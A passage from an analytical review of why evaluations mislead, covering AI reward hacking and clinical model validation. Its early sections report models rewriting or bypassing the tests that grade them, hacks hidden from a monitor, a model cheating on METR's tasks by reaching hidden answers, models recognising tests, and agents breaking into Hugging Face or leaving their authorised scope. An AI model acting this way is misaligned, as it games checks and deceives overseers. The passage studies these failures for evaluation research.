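The spread between models matters more here than a low average. If all ten retina models did equally badly with the new camera, the training data would be the likely cause. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the available images, so any model with the best possible held-out score would have used it. With underspecification, by contrast, one of the ten models may be sound, and choosing it need not reduce held-out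 accuracy. The hospital can find that model only by testing for the behaviour it needs.

A vendor that retrains an approved model with the same data and settings may get a model with the same held-out score that behaves differently on images from a new camera. Stress-test results for the old version would not automatically apply to the new one.

Benchmarks can similarly fail to settle the choice between language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to separate them well. If two models score 92% and 93% on a saturated benchmark, that difference is a poor reason to prefer the second. The paper also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates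 or statistical tests to compare results. This problem differs from underspecification in D'Amour's sense because the models come from different developers and different data.

### Choosing models by the cheating a developer can see

Replacing a learned reward with an automatic check, such as a test that runs a piece of code to see whether it works, may not prevent cheating. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow, and that a model with access to software tools may be able to change the test itself. Developers therefore also look for signs of cheating. If they can recognise only some kinds of cheating, choosing the model with the fewest visible signs can favour one that cheats in other ways.

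In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target using each of a few given numbers exactly once. For example, it could reach 98 by adding 44, 19 and 35. The model had to return both a solution and a copy of the test for checking it, and it earned the full reward if the solution passed that copy.

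This allowed three main kinds of *reward hack*, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task. The model could replace the test with one that always passed, remove the rule about using each number once, or substitute an easier problem. Ward and colleagues could measure all three, but they imagined a developer who could see only the first, so they built a monitor that flagged every hack of that kind and none of the others.

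In an appendix, Ward and colleagues asked which model a developer would choose by ranking models on the reward they earn minus twice their rate of visible hacks. They compared models from several training methods, excluding the paper's proposed method. The top-ranked model had been trained with a penalty for flagged hacks. This kind of training had eliminated the visible hacks, but the model still hacked on 28% of its *trajectories*, or complete attempts at the task.

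Three invented models show why the rule fails. Each figure is a share of all attempts.

| Model | Honest solutions | Visible hacks | Unseen hacks | Reward | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hacks visibly | 65% | 28% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Hacks unseen | 65% | 0% | 28% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Each hack earns one point, but only visible hacks receive a two-point penalty. A larger penalty would lower only the second model's score, so the third model would still have the highest score.

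In the real experiment, the developer had a less harmful candidate, which had trained only on a separate set of programming problems that offered no opportunity to cheat. It had not learned to hack, but it was only slightly better at the puzzle than before, and the rule ranked it lower.

Most of the hacking came from training. The model hacked on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning, while models trained with the penalty later removed the rule about using each number once on an average of about 26% of attempts. Selecting by visible hacks did not create this behaviour, but it missed the unseen hacks and even favoured them, because they raised the reward.

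A check on a second task might also have missed the problem if the developer had looked only for the same visible hack. On a set of programming problems with editable tests, models trained with the penalty used trivially passing tests in only 0.4% of cases. But they wrote the test's expected answers directly into their programs in 29% of cases, compared with 9% before reinforcement learning. The 29% figure is an average of only three training runs, with a standard error of about ten percentage points.

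Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors because penalties would lead to unseen hacking with them, and did not measure how often this happens in practice. Their monitor followed simple rules, whereas a company might use a language model that recognises more kinds of cheating. The 28% is therefore not an estimate for commercial models. The results do show that a model with no visible hacks and a high reward can still be one of the worse candidates.

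### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating also affects the tests that outside evaluators run on finished models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses the *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

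METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored the cheating attempts.

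| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts by the same model.

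Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. The effect is greatest where there are few tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

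The three rules for scoring attempts in which the model cheated also measure different things. Counting these attempts as failures measures how often the model completes the task in the permitted way, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding them assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult. Counting them as successes treats finding a fault in the test as equivalent to doing the work.

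The usual rule gives the lowest estimate of the three, which makes it the least cautious for a gate that blocks dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator should consider the higher estimates too. Undetected cheating raises the usual estimate, since METR would count such an attempt as a success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in its software can change how often a model cheats.

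METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, not on the time-horizon test.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not change its conclusions. METR still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

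### What good behaviour shows if a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often it saw this. METR's tests mainly measured capability, so they do not show how much the model's behaviour changed because it recognised a test.

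The effect on a gate can be large. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound model never misbehaves. An unsound one misbehaves 20% of the time when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. The evaluator runs 20 tests and sees no misbehaviour.

An unsound model that misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise has a 1.2% chance of passing all 20 tests if it never recognises one (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). A clean result then lowers the probability that the model is unsound from 50% to about 1%. If the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 2% of all tests and has a 67% chance of passing all 20. A clean result then lowers the probability that it is unsound only from 50% to 40%.

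Running more tests can make up for this if recognition is random. With 200 clean tests, the probability falls to about 2% even at a recognition rate of 90%. But if all the tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, the model will recognise every one, and running more won't help.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises it, so an evaluator needs to compare the model's behaviour in cases it recognises as tests with its behaviour in cases it takes to be real. Ulurmak and Kurban describe studies that make a related comparison, between conditions where the model has reason to think it is being observed and conditions where it does not. They recommend that any claim about test recognition state the conditions, the scoring procedure and the denominator, meaning the set of cases used to calculate the rate.

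The share of tests that a model identifies as tests can mislead unless it is compared with the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests. A model that describes 30% of tests and 28% of real conversations as tests can barely tell the two apart. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of transcripts that mention testing could underestimate how often it recognises tests.

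METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also detect more serious problems. METR gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing incidents with METR and not training against the model's *chain of thought*, the text it generates while working through a problem. Training against that text could teach a model to hide its intentions. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might be more concerned, because the model could have become better at avoiding detection. METR says that conventional pre-release tests cannot distinguish this from a real improvement, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

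A model that had really improved would also misbehave less in tests, so a good result is hard to interpret unless evaluators have another source of evidence. One such source is the model's chain of thought, which can help evaluators check the reasons for its behaviour, but it may be becoming less useful. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations, the newer GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, but its chain of thought was harder to monitor.

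### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, agents running in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that it then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, strengthened its alignment training and raised the thresholds a model must meet. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it.

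In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to act on a bad alignment result even when this delayed a product.

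A gate's refusal of one unsafe model does not show how many others the tests would miss, because those models would be among the ones that passed. If a gate has a 20% chance of detecting each of ten unsafe models, it has an 89% chance of refusing at least one, but on average it will let eight through. Estimating the gate's sensitivity requires finding out which of the approved models were unsafe.

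A pass for GPT-6 Astra and a refusal for GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore weak evidence that the earlier model was safer in use. The later model may have been worse, or its faults may have been easier for the tests to detect. Comparisons with models from before the summer are even harder, because OpenAI has since changed its thresholds.

The refusal could also lead OpenAI to optimise the model against the tests. If OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 Astra until it passed, the tests would help to shape the model they were meant to evaluate. Suppose the fault remained in each of five retrained versions, and each had an independent 20% chance of passing. The probability that at least one would pass is 67%. A pass would be more convincing on tests that OpenAI had not used to retrain the model or choose between versions.

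## What happened to clinical systems that had passed validation

Finding out which approved models were unsafe requires checking what they did after approval. Hospitals are well placed to do this because they can compare a model's past predictions with what later happened to the patients. Such studies have found several ways a model can pass validation and still serve patients poorly. It may predict the wrong thing, do worse in a new hospital, or get worse over time. It may also change the outcomes that evaluators later use to judge it.

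### An algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who needs one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one that was in use across the United States. At the hospital it studied, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

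The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm would have passed a validation study that compared predicted costs with actual costs, with little sign of racial bias.

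Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including barriers to care and lower trust in the health system.

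Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to reach a clinic and costs $9,000. A perfect cost model would give the first patient a higher score, while a cruder model that couldn't tell them apart would score them equally, which is fairer.

In an industry evaluation, the Society of Actuaries measured how accurately ten widely used algorithms, including this one, predicted costs. Costs were also the proxy used in training, so the evaluation could not show that the proxy was wrong.

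To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect an increase this large from changing the training target, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

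By the usual measures, these two models were quite similar, and each predicted the other's target reasonably well. They differed most in predicting cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the illness model. A test based on cost accuracy would therefore have selected the cost model.

Doctors' review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each risk level.

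The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme can help most. The study shows that the algorithm selected healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients, but not how many hospital admissions or deaths a better choice would have prevented.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

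*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of only 0.63. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. That means that in every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 180 had an alert, but only about 23 of those involved sepsis. Another 47 patients with sepsis got no alert in time.

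Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called its definition, based on billing codes, "imprecise" and not the one that matters to patients.

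A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but not when it began. The timing matters because the original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at 10 a.m., a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, and the model's score jumps at 12:15. The case counts as detected if the evaluator includes every score from the stay, but as missed if the evaluator includes only scores from before 10 a.m. The second method is closer to what the hospital needs, since the alert came too late to help.

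The model's performance depends on the hospital as well as on definition and timing. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. One likely reason is that AUROC depends on which patients the model has to tell apart. Suppose the model ranks a patient with sepsis above another seriously ill patient 75% of the time, and above someone with a minor injury 98% of the time. If a hospital has 900 patients without sepsis and all are seriously ill, the model's AUROC there is 0.75. Adding 2,000 patients with minor injuries raises it to 0.91, although the model is no better at the difficult cases.

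### What a second version changed

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which is based on suspected infection and failing organs. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

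*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and revised versions of Epic's sepsis model over 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The revised model did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were close to the independent ones. Part of the improvement may have come from using the same Sepsis-3 definition in the comparison as in the revised model's training.

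The study also shows how much the result depends on how evaluators count. The table gives figures for the sites with the lowest and highest AUROC. In the rows marked "any time before onset", each visit is one case, and the model succeeds if any score before sepsis began was high enough. In the rows marked "within 4 hours", each score is a separate case, judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

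| Measure for the revised model | Michigan | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, any time before onset | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity, any time before onset | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, within 4 hours | 25% | 37% |
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 20% |

The researchers set the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%. The thresholds differed between sites, so a hospital can't copy another hospital's. A Michigan hospital that used a threshold of 35 would miss more cases than planned.

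On Epic's advice, the evaluation that found 60% sensitivity ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and it excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether the model's accuracy merely depended on actions doctors had already taken. When they counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just two or three points at most sites and by one at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The median warning for correctly flagged patients came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before those orders. This is much better evidence than there was for the original model. However, comparing scores with diagnoses does not show whether doctors used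 the extra hours to treat patients sooner.

### Four systems followed for up to two years

A model that works well when a hospital installs it may perform worse later. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds during that time. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict complications within 30 days. Together they produced about 1.8 million predictions.

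Kopanitsa measured discrimination by AUROC and calibration mainly by the *calibration slope*. The slope is 1 when actual risk rises in step with predicted risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so patients with high and low scores differ less in actual risk than in predicted risk.

| System | AUROC at validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope at validation | First 6 months | Later |
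|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A's calibration intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, a patient whom system A scored at 60% risk in the later period had an actual risk of about 48%, and a patient scored at 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. A ward that sends help to everyone above a fixed risk would then send it to the wrong number of patients, even if the model still ranked them fairly well.

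Kopanitsa concludes that calibration failed earlier and more consistently than discrimination. This fits the numbers for systems A and B but not for D. AUROC and calibration slope are on different scales, so a fall of 0.13 in one can't be compared directly with a fall of 0.01 in the other. Dividing each fall by its standard error, estimated from the published intervals, allows a rough comparison. In the first six months, system A's slope fell by about 3.5 standard errors and its AUROC by about one. System D's slope fell by 1.7 standard errors and its AUROC by 2.1, and in the later period by 3.0 and 4.9, so its discrimination deteriorated at least as early as its calibration. System C's calibration worsened somewhat, while its AUROC hardly changed.

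The difference matters for repairs, because recalibration can't restore a lost ability to rank patients.

The decline was more closely correlated with changes in the hospital's data than with changes in its patients. In all four systems, the calibration slope fell as more of the model's inputs were missing. Shifts in patients' demographics had almost no clear relation to the slope. These correlations cover only a few dozen months, so they do not prove that missing inputs caused the decline. They are still useful for monitoring because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks to arrive.

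The first drop in the table may also have little to do with time. Validation data are often more complete than the data a model receives on a ward, so some of the drop could have been present from the first day of use. The further drop after six months is harder to explain this way. Four systems from one organisation are too few to show how fast clinical models usually decline, and Kopanitsa warns against treating the rates as universal.

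### How a harmful model can look accurate

All of these studies compare predictions with patients' later outcomes, but if doctors act on the predictions, the model influences those outcomes. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients through the decisions it prompts and still show good discrimination afterwards.

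Suppose a hospital treats 200 cancer patients with radiotherapy, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes little difference to the patients with slow-growing tumours but helps the others a great deal.

| Tumour | Patients | Survive a year with radiotherapy | Survive a year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 10 |

A developer trains a model on these patients, all of whom had radiotherapy. It correctly predicts 80% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, to spare them a burdensome treatment. This excludes patients with fast tumours, and only 10 of them survive the year instead of 40.

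When the hospital checks the model on the next 200 patients, its AUROC has risen to 0.85. The model predicted that patients with fast tumours would do badly, and they now do even worse, so the two groups are easier to tell apart. The model would pass a test that required its AUROC to hold up after deployment, even though it had caused 30 deaths.

A calibration check gives some warning, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 10% survive. But the usual fix, recalibrating the model to predict 10%, would make matters worse. The predictions would become accurate and seem to confirm that treating fast tumours is hopeless. The model would then have an AUROC of 0.85 and perfect calibration, while the hospital would still be withholding a treatment that would save 30 in every 100 of these patients.

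Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed patients' outcomes, so it was of no use for those decisions. In the example, the recalibrated model meets this condition because it merely continues a policy already in place. A hospital that hopes a model will improve survival should therefore expect the model's original predictions to become wrong.

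Feedback can also make a good model score badly. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of deterioration for 100 patients and a 10% risk for another 100, and both figures are right under ordinary care. Its AUROC is 0.77. Nurses then watch the high-risk group closely and reduce its risk to 10%. Using the model has prevented 50 cases of deterioration, but its AUROC is now 0.5 because the two groups have the same outcomes, so a hospital that judged it by AUROC would switch it off.

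This makes the decline that Kopanitsa measured harder to interpret. System A's scores could prompt ward teams to act earlier, and successful action would also have lowered its AUROC and worsened its calibration. The outcome it predicted stayed at 8.7% to 9.1% of cases, which suggests that any such effect was small. Kopanitsa mentioned such feedback but did not model it.

The revised Epic model's alerts may have improved its measured performance. Its scores triggered live alerts during the evaluation, while the original model ran silently. The Sepsis-3 definition counts an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that led a doctor to order them could therefore turn a borderline patient into a recorded case of sepsis, which would count as a correct prediction. Early treatment could just as well have prevented organ failure and caused a correct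 alert to be counted as false. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, but this would also have happened if the two effects had cancelled out.

### What these records cannot settle

To know whether a model helped, a hospital would need to know what would have happened to the same patients without it. Only one of these outcomes can be observed for each patient, a problem that *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) describes for treatments in general. Comparing the hospital before and after deployment is a poor substitute because staffing, treatments and the mix of patients change too. Comparing patients who got an alert with those who did not is worse because the model flags patients at higher risk.

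Even the finding that the original Epic model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases leaves this open. The missed alerts did little damage if doctors recognised most of those patients without help, but could have done much more than the figure suggests if doctors had come to rely on the alerts. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the cost algorithm with better algorithms, not with a hospital that had none, so it may have directed help more fairly or less fairly than whatever method a hospital would otherwise have used.

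The published cases also can't show how often approved models fail. The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by 4 September 2026, according to Baser, and hospitals use other software that never needed authorisation. Abdelqader and colleagues say that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Researchers have more reason to test a model that is widely used and already under suspicion, and journals are more likely to publish a surprising failure than a report that a model still works.

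People can also overlook a model's other results when one failure becomes famous. The Michigan study's AUROC of 0.63 became the best-known figure for the Epic Sepsis Model, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the original version that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The Michigan figure alone would therefore have understated the model's performance at some hospitals and overstated it at others.

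Some failures are probably never published. A hospital that finds a purchased model unhelpful can switch it off and has little reason to write up the result, and the vendor has even less. The literature may therefore overstate how often well-known models fail while missing many failures of obscure ones, and these two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

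## Randomised studies of people using medical AI

Hospital records can't show how patients would have fared without a model. A randomised study can provide that comparison, because chance decides who uses the model. Researchers can also compare the results of people using a model with those of the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), an early trial of this kind, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher.

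### Members of the public using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

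One study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
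|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of the three models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and gave the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named one in a third of their responses, the control group did so in about 47%.

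Information got lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two participants described the signs of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

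Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the difference between the models alone and the people using them. A response counted as correct if at least one of its conditions was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it doesn't explain why people did better without a chatbot.

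The participants were also healthy people playing a part. Real patients know their own symptoms better but may be frightened or in pain.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested were old when the paper appeared in February 2026. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The study is therefore better evidence about testing methods than about current chatbots.

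### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They first gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it were less than 20% accurate.

For the other test, they replaced each participant with a language model that played the patient, and ran 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with about 95% for the models alone and about a third for real participants. The simulation reproduced part of the drop, but was much worse at showing which scenarios would cause problems.

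For the course of action, the slope between simulated and real accuracy was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that real participants would be about 33 percentage points more accurate in a scenario every simulated patient got right than in one every simulated patient got wrong. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so a moderate relation is still possible.

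Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people varied much more in what they told the chatbot and in what they did with its advice.

### Dividing the fall from 95% to 34%

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used Bean and colleagues' data to estimate what caused the fall in how often conditions were named, by changing one feature of the test at a time.

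| Test | Accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the description, and the model answers once | 95% | |
| Patients write it, and the model answers once | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and model have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants give their own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points to *task assumptions*, which researchers can check using conversation records, and the other 30 to *outcome assumptions*, which they can check only with data on what people decide or what happens to them. By this estimate, a better benchmark could close only about half of the gap.

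The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. The table has no result for doctor-written descriptions in a conversation, but if the model had scored 90% in that test, switching to conversation first would have lowered the score by only 5 points. Switching to patients' own descriptions would then have lowered it by another 26, for the same total of 31.

The split between task and outcome assumptions can also change with the order in which they are counted. Participants' 34% is about 53% of the model's 64%. If they had kept the same proportion of the model's original 95%, they would have scored about 50%. Counting human decisions first would then attribute 45 of the 61 points to those decisions and only 16 to the task assumptions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on order and offer it as a rough way to decide which assumptions to test first.

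The estimate also comes from a single experiment with ten scenarios and three models from 2024. Raman and colleagues use it to illustrate their proposals, which include BenchmarkCards for documenting a benchmark's assumptions and a staged evaluation for testing them. Bean and colleagues did not measure anyone's health, so the 30-point loss covers only the step from the chatbot's suggestions to a person's answer. More could be lost between that answer and the patient's recovery.

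### Health workers' opinions and laboratory results

Some evaluators ask the people who use a model whether it helps. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared such opinions with laboratory tests at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study covered 660 patient visits between January and May 2025 and used GPT-4, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

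A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving comments from the model. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment, and rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Each patient therefore served as their own comparison. After an early software error, the researchers randomised the order of the two versions, leaving 491 visits for the blinded ratings. For ethical reasons, nobody used the model's advice for treatment, so the study could not measure its effect on patients' health.

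The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but 56% of those who answered a survey at the end agreed that its advice contained errors. Workers had to fill in an explanation when they reported an error during a visit, which may have discouraged reports. A hospital that monitored a model by counting staff complaints could get a similarly low figure.

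To check the plans, the researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The table converts the published rates into numbers of patients. "Unneeded tests" are tests that came back negative or that the worker ordered for someone without relevant symptoms.

| Condition | Patients with it | Missed by original plans | Missed by revised plans | Unneeded tests, original | Unneeded tests, revised |
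|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 2 | 3 | 300 | 278 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 of 354 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 38 |
| Anaemia | 49 of 449 | 45 | 44 | 37 | 60 |

The original plans would have found 19 of the 79 cases and the revised plans 20. Unneeded tests fell for malaria but rose for the other two conditions, and the total rose from 362 to 376. The model clearly changed which tests the health workers ordered, but hardly improved their choice of whom to test.

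The on-site physicians also saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a medicine, and the share with the most serious expected harm fell by about one percentage point, a borderline result. Any benefit may therefore have come from a few patients at risk of large mistakes.

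The effect was small partly because health workers could not reliably tell good advice from bad. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but chose the helpful ones only slightly more often than chance.

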